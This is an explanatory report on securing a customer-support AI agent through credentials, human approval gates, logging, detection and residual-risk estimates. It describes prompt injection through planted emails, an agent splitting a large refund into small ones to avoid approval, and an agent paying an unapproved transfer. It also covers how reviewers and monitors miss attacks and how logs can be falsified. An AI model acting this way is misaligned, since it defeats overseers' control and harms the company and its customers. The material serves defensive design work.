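The support agent could gain broad access through three reasonable decisions. The mail administrator approves the mailbox, the sales team approves the customer records and the finance team approves billing. Each considers only one system, so nobody has decided that one program should be able to connect a customer's complaints, home address and refunds. If the company later adds a delivery tracker, the agent will also have data on when that customer is at home to receive a parcel.

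This affects scenario C because software often stores an agent's tokens together. A thief who steals the whole store, instead of a single token that opens one system, can do everything the agent can without being bound by its instructions. Reviews should therefore assess each agent's access across all systems instead of assessing each system separately. This is only practical if each agent has its own identity, because a reviewer looking at a shared service account would see the combined access of every program that uses it.

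Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend just-in-time access, where a system grants access for one task and then withdraws it. If the support agent spent two minutes on each email, it would work for 800 hours a year and need its credentials about 9% of the time. A thief who copied its storage at any other time would find no usable credentials. But the service that issues the credentials would still need permanent authority to do so, and would become a better target than the agent.

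The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. Its severity ratings are expert judgements, as its authors acknowledge, and eight of the 15 risks in the first three groups are rated "critical", so the ratings don't help a company decide which risks to address first. Some of the evidence is also weak. The paper attributes the losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to an ungoverned automated agent, but the cause was a faulty update to security software, and no stolen credential was involved.

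### NIST's concept paper and what followed

On 5 February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. Most of the questions in the concept paper by Booth and colleagues are ones the support company faces too:

- Should an agent's identity be permanent, or last only for one task?
- How should an organisation issue, update and revoke an agent's keys?
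- What does least privilege mean if nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do?
- When an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
- How can an agent prove that it is acting on someone's behalf?
- How can a record connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it?
- After a prompt injection has succeeded, what limits the damage?

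The project is meant to cover agents inside organisations, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help the support company handle a refund request from a customer's own agent.

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. NIST used the responses in its August post, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. The demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November, and the practice guide promised in the concept paper is some way off.

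New standards are no more settled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares several proposals for authorising agents. Two of them were developed independently but are both called AAuth, and one of these would extend OAuth. A company choosing connectors now is probably safest with ordinary OAuth, short-lived tokens and proof of possession where the supplier offers it. NIST judged in August that the essential tools already exist.

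### When the right agent does the wrong thing

None of these measures protects against a misled agent. In scenario A, the support agent has its own identity, a token 20 minutes old and a private key that never left its machine. A planted email leads it to open other customers' records. The database checks the token's signature, expiry time, audience and scope, and every check passes because the call does come from the support agent. The calls in scenarios B and D pass the same checks.

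A credential can help with scenario A only if it grants a narrower permission, such as the one-customer limit. SpruceID, a digital identity company, told NIST that a firm boundary on what an agent can do limits the damage when an injection succeeds.

Delegation can make a misled agent's actions look better authorised than they were. If a planted email leads to a refund, the record may correctly state that the agent acted on Marta's authority, although she never saw the email and wouldn't have approved the payment. Her approval at step 3, months earlier, covered a type of action and is poor evidence that she wanted this particular refund. Kotz summarises comments to NIST from two industry coalitions that want records to distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did.

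## Human approval

Permissions and credentials stop the support agent from doing things it should never do. They are less useful for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, such as a $90 refund for a lamp that the customer says arrived broken. The company can use an approval gate to have a person decide each of these cases.

### Approving, watching, stopping and auditing

Besides approval, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list live monitoring, interruption of a running task, and auditing afterwards as points of human control. Unlike approval, all three let the action go ahead if nobody is paying attention.

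Interruption works for slow failures, such as the mistaken clean-up in scenario D if the company slows it by limiting edits per hour. A refund or an email goes through before anyone can react. An audit can find a wrong refund in time for the company to ask for the money back, but it can't recover a leaked record.

People who work with agents often shift from approving an agent's actions to interrupting them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent more than a loss of oversight. That is plausible for a programmer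 watching the screen, but the support agent also works at night, when nobody is there to interrupt it.

### Where to put the gates

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. Safe, reversible actions go ahead, recoverable ones go ahead with a notice to the user, and irreversible or high-stakes ones wait for approval. Dayos used a similar approach to sort its IT tickets.

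The guide puts email in the middle tier, as something the user can undo, while IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible. IMDA's view fits scenario A better.

A rule based only on reversibility would require approval for almost every task the support agent handles, because the agent usually finishes by emailing a customer, which Anthropic's study gives as an example of an irreversible action. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in the study appeared irreversible, but nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering. The company therefore has to consider impact as well. A reply about the sender's own order can go out without approval, while a reply with an attachment or a second person's details should wait.

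Uncertainty is another reason to require approval. For example, deciding whether to refund a customer who says a parcel never came takes more judgement than refunding a charge that billing shows twice. IMDA also advises denying an action by default when no approval policy covers it or no reviewer is available.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. The agent's own uncertainty is a weaker guide. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. A planted email can also lead the agent to conclude that it has no reason to ask.

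### Whether harmful actions reach the gate

Human approval stops all harmful high-impact actions if four conditions hold: every such action is held for review before it runs, the reviewer has enough information to judge it, the reviewer has the time and attention to do so, and the reviewer rejects it.

There is some good evidence that software can block most harmful actions before they happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate outside the model that blocked any action its monitoring software flagged or could not judge. Of 120 attack runs, the gate reduced the number in which one agent carried out harmful actions from 52 to 6, and the other from 58 to 7. Both agents ran on small models, and the test had no human reviewer.

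An approval gate has to check the action the agent takes. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test set in a simulated bank, a manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent then found evidence for a larger sum and requested approval for $51,800. The agent checked the new request, saw it was still pending, and transferred the $51,800 anyway. The manager approved the request three minutes later. An approval should therefore cover one amount and one recipient, and the payment system should compare both with the payment before releasing any money.

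Some harmful actions never go to a human for approval. The thief in scenario C can call the billing system directly, and most of the mistaken refunds in scenario B are too small for anyone to want to review them.

### A large refund in small pieces

Splitting a refund gets around an approval requirement just as it gets around the $200 limit. If the company requires approval above $100 and a customer demands $360, the agent can pay four refunds of $90 without asking anyone. It may do this without intending to deceive, for example if it learns from an error message that refunds above $100 need approval and looks for another way to finish the task.

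*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes the same fault in purchasing, where three purchases each follow the rules but together exceed a daily limit. Every check works correctly, but none covers the total. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents with a request for an immediate $1,200 refund, which they were supposed to pass to a person. Nine partial refunds stayed within the per-call limit but broke the required procedure. The paper concludes that preventing them would require another rule, such as a manager's recorded authorisation.

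The company can instead base the approval limit on a customer's total refunds. If the limit is $100 in 30 days, the first $90 refund goes out and the second waits for approval. *ActWithin* (2026) notes that AP2, a standard for payments by agents, already has cumulative budgets and limits on the number of payments. The total should include refunds still in progress, or the agent could start all four before the billing system records the first. An attacker with four customer accounts could still collect $90 on each, so the company also needs its daily cap on all refunds.

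### Approval tied to the economic effect

A total for refunds still doesn't count other ways the agent can give away value, such as issuing store credit or extending a subscription for free. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, June 2026) proposes basing approval on an action's effect instead of its name. The company labels every tool that can give away something of value, and a person must approve any call to a labelled tool. Tallam argues that an agent then can't avoid approval by splitting a large refund into smaller ones.

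The same idea applies to information. If a rule requires approval only for sending external email, an agent could get around it by adding an outsider to a meeting, because the calendar invitation sends that person the details. A rule requiring approval to send information outside the company would cover both.

Tallam measured the core decision-making software, which took a few millionths of a second per decision, and left a test with a live agent as the next step. The refund case is a worked example.

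The proposal prevents splitting by requiring approval for every payment, whatever its size, but the example leaves out the work this creates. If the support company pays $800 a day in refunds averaging $40, a person would have to approve 20 a day, or 7,300 a year, and nearly all of them would be correct. If the company exempts small refunds to avoid this, the agent can once again split a large refund into small ones. It is probably best to combine the two ideas and require approval once the total value given to a customer, in any form, passes $100 in 30 days.

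Someone also has to label each tool's risk correctly. A "change delivery address" tool doesn't look like a payment tool, but an agent could use it to send a $900 laptop to a thief.

### Whether the reviewer sees enough

An action can look harmless when the reviewer sees only the last step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer sees no reason to refuse.

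The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
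| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the facts around the effect seems to have helped further, but the study was too small to confirm this. After statistical adjustment, reviewers did 7.9 percentage points better with that arrangement than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers did equally badly with both screens, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests on each.

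Better displays can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster but raised their false confidence.

### An approval request for a refund

Suppose a customer who received a $60 refund two weeks ago now wants $90 for a broken lamp. The total would pass $100, so the request goes to Marta, the support manager. A useful request might look like this:

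| Part of the request | What Marta reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund $90 to the card that paid for order 5123 |
| Company rule | Refund damaged goods once the customer has sent a photo |
| Combined effect | This customer will have received $150 in refunds in 30 days |
| Company records | The customer paid $90 for this order and has had no refund on it |
| Customer's claims | The lamp arrived broken, and an employee has already promised a refund |
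| Missing | A photo, and any record of the promise |
| If this is a mistake | The company can ask for the money back but may not get it |
| Choices | Approve, refuse, or ask the customer for a photo |

The approval request separates records from claims because the agent may present both as facts. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket in which a customer falsely claims that staff agreed to a full refund, to test whether the agent repeats the claim as true. The records must also concern the order being refunded. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) stresses that the amount of one charge can't support a refund of another, even if the amounts match.

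Software should fill in the records from billing, not from the agent's summary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, but IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. A fluent explanation could also persuade Marta to approve a bad refund, so the company should probably leave the reasoning out or put it last.

### Whether the reviewer has time and attention

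At 33 seconds each, checking all 96,000 of the agent's tool calls would take 880 hours a year, about half of a full-time job. If the $100 rule sends 1,200 refunds a year to Marta, checking them would take her only 11 hours. The company can easily spare that time, but it also has to consider how carefully she will check each refund.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. Reviewer fatigue makes it worse, because people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading new ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and an earlier post put the figure at 93%. Nearly all of these requests may deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they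 read some requests, although people may also reject a plan as a matter of taste.

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

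The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Marta would. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, the drop over the session is a strong reason not to ask for approval dozens of times a day.

### Whether the reviewer refuses wrong actions

Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests even with the simplest screen, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that the volunteers' only task was to review requests, half of which were harmful. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is much closer to a normal working day.

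Marta would get about three requests a day, fewer than a programmer would, but harmful ones would also be rare. Suppose 12 of the year's 1,200 requests are wrong. If Marta did as well as the volunteers who had the best screen, she would stop about nine of them. She would also refuse about 168 correct refunds, so only one refusal in 20 would be justified. In practice, she would soon learn that most requests are fine and refuse far fewer, but she would probably also miss more of the wrong ones. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, she would stop one or two of the 12.

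These rates come from other tasks, so they can't predict Marta's performance. But they show that the fourth premise is weak even when the other three hold, and that an assessor shouldn't assume an approval gate stops every wrong action it receives.

### Asking less often

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask people to approve fewer actions. Fixed rules can settle many cases without a person. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer asks for a refund to a Mastercard for an order paid with a gift card. Software checks the request against the order's payment history, rejects it and tells the agent why. The agent explains this to the customer, who accepts a refund to the gift card.

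If a company doesn't remove unnecessary approval prompts, its staff may do so themselves. Anthropic found that almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to skip some prompts, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests removing the approval gate from a type of action that users always approve. This is risky because tired reviewers also approve everything. Before removing a gate, the company should carefully check that a sample of past approvals was correct. It should keep the gate if a single mistake could be very expensive, even if mistakes have been rare.

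Batching reduces interruptions by putting several requests on one screen. A reviewer could check the day's refunds together at 4 p.m. and notice, for example, that three customers gave the same explanation. But customers would have to wait, and one bad refund is easy to overlook in a list of 20 with a single "approve all" button. Batches work better if they are small and the reviewer has to decide on each request separately.

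### Automatic review

A second model can review routine actions so that people see only the difficult ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that it allowed. Its performance didn't decline during long sessions.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. However, Willison notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if an attack succeeded.

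Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a less favourable trial of an earlier version, in which the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An automatic reviewer for refunds could make a similar error by accepting a customer's written claim that an employee had already agreed.

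Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding the agent's explanations and any outside text from the automatic reviewer. The support company can't copy this design completely, because refund decisions often depend on what the customer wrote. The company could let the automatic reviewer approve refunds that billing records fully support, such as those for duplicate charges, and send the rest to Marta. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

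### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to respond. If reviewers rarely reject or change anything, they may be approving everything automatically, and short response times may point to bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's.

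Both measures are easy to collect but ambiguous. A reviewer who refuses 1% of requests is doing well if only 1% are wrong, but is missing most of the errors if 10% are. If the company sets a target for refusals, staff can meet it by refusing valid refunds. A quick decision may come from a clear screen, since Hossain's volunteers were faster and more accurate when they saw the combined effect than when they saw the full log. Comparing reviewers can also mislead, because a careful reviewer will look like an outlier on a team where everyone else approves everything.

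Seeded test cases measure the reviewers' accuracy directly. The company occasionally adds to the queue a request it knows is wrong, such as a refund to the wrong J. Smith or a second refund for the same broken lamp. It records the reviewer's decision and makes sure that no money is paid if the reviewer approves the request.

This takes more cases than a company might expect. If Marta catches 14 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, at the 95% confidence level. Seeds also add to her work, and she may learn to recognise them if they all look alike. She may feel tricked, so the company should tell her that it uses them, but not when. Two seeds a month would give 24 results after a year, enough to notice if she misses most of them. In that case, the company should tighten the agent's refund permissions instead of relying on the gate.

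## Logging and detection

Marta will approve some bad refunds, and many of the agent's mistakes will never reach her, so the company also needs a log, a running record of what the agent does. A log can help the company notice a failure sooner, undo it and find out who was responsible. It doesn't prevent failures by itself, because the money has usually gone or the record has changed by the time an entry appears. The log also supplies real figures for the next assessment, such as the number of wrong refunds.

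The benefit of logging varies by scenario. In scenario D, the company can use the log to find and repair the damaged records. In scenario A, the log shows which customers the company has to warn. Without it, the company might have to warn all of them.

### What a record should contain

Someone who wasn't there should be able to work out from the log what the agent did, what led to it and what allowed it. Suppose the customer with the broken lamp sent a photo and Marta approved the $90 refund. The record might look like this:

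| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and case number | 12 March, 14:06:31, case 20417 |
| Person | Customer 3381, who wrote in, and Marta, on whose authority the agent acted |
| Agent | Support agent |
| Model version | The model's exact name and version, with version 14 of the standing instructions |
| Material read | Email 88120 and its photo, version 7 of the customer record |
| Tool call | Issue refund |
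| Parameters | $90, order 5123, original card |
| Credential | Token number 6F2, valid until 15:00, refunds for customer 3381 only |
| Approval | Request 412, which Marta approved at 14:05 for $90 on order 5123 |
| Result | Paid, billing reference R-9917 |

Logging the model version lets the company check whether wrong refunds became more common after an update. The logged result needs a third option besides "paid" and "failed", for timeouts that leave the outcome unknown.

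The credential field should show both which token was used and what it allowed. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. They treat permissions separately from identity because knowing who acted doesn't explain why the system let them. They also warn that a detailed log may still lack the evidence someone needs.

Audit records can easily omit the parameters of an agent's action. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, lists the minimum contents of an agent's audit record, including the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the action, the authorisation decision and the time. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a later version of the draft doesn't require details such as an email's recipient. Without such details, the records of a $9 refund and a $190 refund would look the same.

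The approval field should point to a record that the agent didn't write. In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address, and the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. But the server that issues approvals has no record of approving that email. The click shows only that something happened under the user's account, so the firm's claim fails.

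The law will also require some companies to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this applies from December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An agent that answers customers and pays small refunds probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could be.

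### Ten minutes or eight hours

Suppose that in scenario D the agent wrongly changes 50 records a minute. The limit of 30 edits an hour would prevent this, so assume the company hasn't set it. If each record takes ten minutes to repair by hand, and staff cost $30 an hour, the loss depends almost entirely on when the agent stops:

| When the agent stops | Records changed | Repair time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
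| After 10 minutes, because of an alert | 500 | 83 hours | $2,500 |
| After 8 hours, when staff notice | 24,000 | 4,000 hours | $120,000 |

On GovTech's scale, the first loss would score 2 for impact and the second 4.

The alert has to lead to action. If it goes out at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 7 a.m., the number of records affected is again 24,000. IMDA advises deciding in advance what each type of alert should trigger. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might pause the agent until a person has reviewed the alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. For D, the software could suspend the edit tool but still let the agent read records and draft replies.

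One of IMDA's example alert rules is triggered by too many repeated tool calls within a set time. Since the support agent rarely edits more than 15 records an hour, the company could set an alert at 30 edits in ten minutes. The faulty clean-up would reach 30 edits in 36 seconds. However, if the alert software reads new log entries only every ten minutes, the agent could change 500 records before the alert is raised. The company should measure the whole delay by running a harmless clean-up on test records and timing how long the agent takes to stop.

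An alert on editing speed won't catch slow errors, such as three wrong addresses a day, so someone also has to check a random sample of edits. An alert doesn't replace a limit on edits either. With a limit of 30 an hour, the agent could change only 240 records in eight hours, fewer than it would change in ten minutes without a limit.

### Restoring the records

The repair costs above assume that staff fix each record by hand. Software can do it much faster, but only if the old values still exist. Either the customer database has to keep earlier versions, or the log has to record the old value beside the new one. The company must keep the old values for longer than a mistake is likely to go unnoticed. If it deletes them after 14 days and finds the error on day 20, the log will show which records are wrong but not their old values.

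The company also has to separate the agent's edits from everyone else's, because restoring last night's backup of the whole database would erase the day's correct changes too. If each edit carries a case number, the company can restore only the fields that the faulty task changed. A customer may have corrected their own address after the agent changed it, so if a field's current value differs from the one the agent wrote, the software should leave it alone and pass it to a person.

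Restoring the data doesn't recall a parcel that has gone to a wrong address, so staff need to check what happened while the records were wrong. They may also have to restore an earlier version of the agent. If a change to the standing instructions caused the clean-up, the agent might otherwise repeat it the next day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that they can be restored.

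### Why agents' logs are hard to use

The five countries' agencies warn that each entry in a misused agent's log can look legitimate. In scenario A, the sign of trouble is the pattern of 40 customer lookups following one email, so an alert has to count lookups per email.

Fragmented logs make such patterns harder to see. The mailbox, customer database, billing system and agent each keep their own log, perhaps with different clocks and customer numbers. In the agencies' example, several agents share the work of approving payments or updating records, and after an error nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused it. Attaching the same case number to every call in a case helps, but the connectors have to pass it on and the business systems have to store it.

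Full logs would also be far too long to read, though cheap to store. At 50 kilobytes a call, the support agent's 96,000 calls would take up less than 5 gigabytes a year, much of it repetition because the model's input includes the same instructions every time. IMDA suggests prioritizing high-risk activities such as payments and database changes. The company could keep full records of refunds, edits and replies, and shorter ones of routine lookups.

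Tools may act outside the systems that the company monitors. The agent's log can show that the agent called "send reply", but not that a malicious connector sent a second copy elsewhere. That copy would appear only in mail system or network logs, and the company may have neither if the connector runs on a supplier's computers.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents should have no write access to logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them. The software around the model can send log entries to a separate service that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

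A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if the data does. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each log entry contains a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash, which the software calculates from those two items and the entry's content. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 501, so they would have to recalculate every later hash too. An administrator could do this, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that the administrator can't change.

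The hash chain protects entries only after they are written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's software write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs, the software left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times. Records can also be wrong without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used program, left out tool calls that the model had requested in 19 of 28 runs, because it rejected the model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

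Reading records carefully is a poor way to detect alterations. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, one of the better model readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. Comparing the records with a second log, which the researchers kept outside the agent's software, worked far better. In one set of runs, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were coding tasks, but the comparison worked because the second log had a different writer, and that reason applies to any agent.

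The support company already has such writers in its billing and mail systems. Each night it can check that every refund in billing also appears in the agent's log, and vice versa. A refund that appears only in the agent's log may mean a customer is still waiting for money. One that appears only in billing may mean an entry was lost from the log, or that a thief is using the agent's token. The comparison is therefore one of the few ways to notice scenario C, provided no other program or employee shares the agent's account.

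### Secrets and personal data in logs

A full log of the support agent's work could leak the same data as the customer database, along with any passwords customers had put in their emails. The log should therefore identify a token by number and never contain the token itself. It can also refer to an email by number instead of copying the text, as in the sample record, but this works only while the mailbox keeps the email.

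*aiAuthZ* reconciles deleting personal data with keeping a log that nobody can alter. It calculates each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the sensitive text instead of the text itself, so the software can later erase the text and the chain of hashes still passes its check. This protects long texts better than short ones, because someone could recover a phone number by trying every possible number until the fingerprint matched.

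According to *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Uber automatically removes secrets from the logs of its employees' AI agents where possible, keeps the logs for 13 months and lets only security staff see them. A shorter period would expose less data, but planted text can sit in a customer note for months before the agent reads it. The support company could erase most message text after 90 days and keep the rest of each entry longer.

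### Whether language models can recognise risk in logs

People can't read every log, so a company might ask a language model to check them for risks. Fu, Zhang and Wang tested this in *Can LLM Infer Risk Information From MCP Server System Logs?* (2026, first released in November 2025). They defined nine types of risk, including data theft, malicious code and flooding a log to hide activity. Ten language models then wrote 1,800 logs, half of them risky and half harmless but deliberately similar to the risky ones.

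In the test, an agent answered 471 user requests using harmless dummy MCP servers. Each tool result came with a randomly chosen log, and the agent had to warn the user if the log suggested a risk. About half the cases were risky. The table gives the reported accuracy, along with false-alarm and miss rates calculated from the study's average counts.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless cases flagged | Risky cases missed |
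|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 49% | 11% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 83% | 14% | 20% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 74% | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 28% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 56% | 92% | 0% |

Doubao 1.5 and GPT-5 have almost the same accuracy, but Doubao misses nearly half the risks and GPT-5 raises far more false alarms. False alarms matter more in a real company, where risky cases are rare. If 12 of the support company's 24,000 emails a year led to a risky log, a model with Doubao's rates would catch about six and raise 450 false alarms. One with GPT-5's rates would catch about nine and raise 6,800.

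The training result is encouraging because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that a company could run itself. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers. When it was trained only to imitate correct answers, its accuracy was 61% because it flagged too many harmless logs.

Synthetic logs limit what these figures can show. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that logs written by language models may be biased and lack variety, and that a real log would depend on what the tool had just done. The trained model's test logs came from different models than its training logs, but all ten models wrote logs from the same instructions, so the trained model may have partly learned the style those instructions produced. More fundamentally, an attacker who controls an MCP server can often control what it logs, and may leave out evidence of the attack. The tested models are also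 old now, and newer ones may do better.

### Detection in real agent records

Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Uber, report that the company's detection system ran for over ten months on real work and processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Every hour, software on employees' computers collects their prompts, the agents' reasoning and the tool calls. One language model does a light screening of each session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones using the tools' source code, known attack methods and company policies.

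In a prepared test, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. During real work, 34% of the alerts that human analysts reviewed were real problems, 17% were correct but harmless (mostly internal security tests), and 49% were false. Many of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions that the system had flagged out of caution. The number of attacks it missed during real work is unknown because analysts labelled only the sessions it flagged.

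At Uber, the most common real problem was an employee or agent exposing a password or key. By the time an alert appeared, the secret had often already left the company, and there were soon too many alerts to review by hand. Uber therefore added a simple check that blocks prompts containing secrets before they reach the agent. Of the 212 items the check flagged, 206 were real secrets.

Hourly collection would also be too slow for scenario D, because the agent could change 3,000 records before anyone looked. For scenario A, the support company could copy Uber's second approach and block any reply that contains another customer's email address or order number. An attacker might get around this by asking the agent to disguise the data, such as by spelling out the numbers, so the company would still need the alert on unusual lookups.

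## Judging the risk that remains

After choosing its controls, the company scores its scenarios again with them in place. IMDA notes that some risk will always remain, however carefully an organisation selects its uses and limits its agents. The company has to decide whether it can tolerate that risk. It needs an estimate of the risk, someone with the authority to accept it, and a date when the acceptance expires.

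### From 1.2 leaks a year to 0.06

The company expects 12 planted emails a year in scenario A. If 10% of them work, there will be an average of 1.2 leaks a year. Suppose a filter cuts the success rate to 1%, and a reviewer then catches half the attacks that get past it. The last column below uses the same formula as the earlier yearly estimates.

| Controls | Success rate per email | Expected leaks per year | Chance of at least one |
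|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the basic design | 10% | 1.2 | 72% |
| Filter | 1% | 0.12 | 11% |
| Filter and reviewer | 0.5% | 0.06 | 6% |

The reviewer's 50% is a guess, and experiments on human approval have found both better and worse rates.

These figures cover only likelihood. The one-customer limit, which stops the agent from opening anyone's record but the sender's, reduces the impact. Suppose a leak of the whole database would cost $1.5 million and a leak of one record $2,000. Without the limit, 0.06 leaks a year would cost an average of $90,000 a year. If the limit has a 1% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use, the average falls to about $1,000 a year. About $900 of that comes from the possible flaw in the limit, which is database software the company can test directly.

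### When two controls miss the same emails

The figure of 0.06 holds only if the reviewer does as well on emails that get past the filter as on any others. This is doubtful, because an email that looks ordinary enough to pass the filter may well look ordinary to a person too.

Two controls that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if they fail independently. But if one planted email in ten is well disguised, and both controls catch all the crude ones and none of the disguised ones, they will together miss 10%, so the second control adds nothing.

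Most real pairs of controls probably fall between fully independent and fully correlated. If each control misses a fraction *m* of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then both miss the same attack in a fraction *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*) of cases. With *m* at 10%, a correlation of zero gives 1% and a correlation of 1 gives 10%. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent controls.

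In the worst case for scenario A, the reviewer catches nothing that the filter missed. The expected number of leaks then rises back to 0.12, and the yearly chance of a leak to 11%.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend overlapping layers of security instead of a single mechanism. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two checks that share a model, or that both rely on the agent's summary, are likely to make the same mistakes. The one-customer limit adds more protection because the database enforces it without using the email's contents.

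### Testing controls together

To find out how often two controls fail together, the company has to run the same attacks against both. Suppose it writes 200 planted emails and, for each one, the reply that a misled agent would send. It tests the filter on all the emails and an automatic reply check on all the replies, including those the filter would have prevented. The results might be:

| | Reply check catches it | Reply check misses it |
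|---|---|---|
| Filter catches it | 172 | 8 |
| Filter misses it | 8 | 12 |

Each control misses 20 of the 200 attacks, or 10%. If the controls failed independently, both would miss the same attack about twice, but this happens 12 times. The reply check catches 90% of all attacks but only 40% of those that get past the filter, and the company should use the 40% in its calculation. That figure is based on only 20 attacks, so its 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 61%. To narrow the range, the company needs more emails that get past the filter. It can also use these emails to test human reviewers, without taking up their time with attacks that would never reach them.

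The testers should know about both controls and try to write emails that beat them together, as a determined attacker would. They should also switch off one control at a time to check, for example, that replies wait if the reply check crashes instead of going out unchecked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including filters, monitors and human review.

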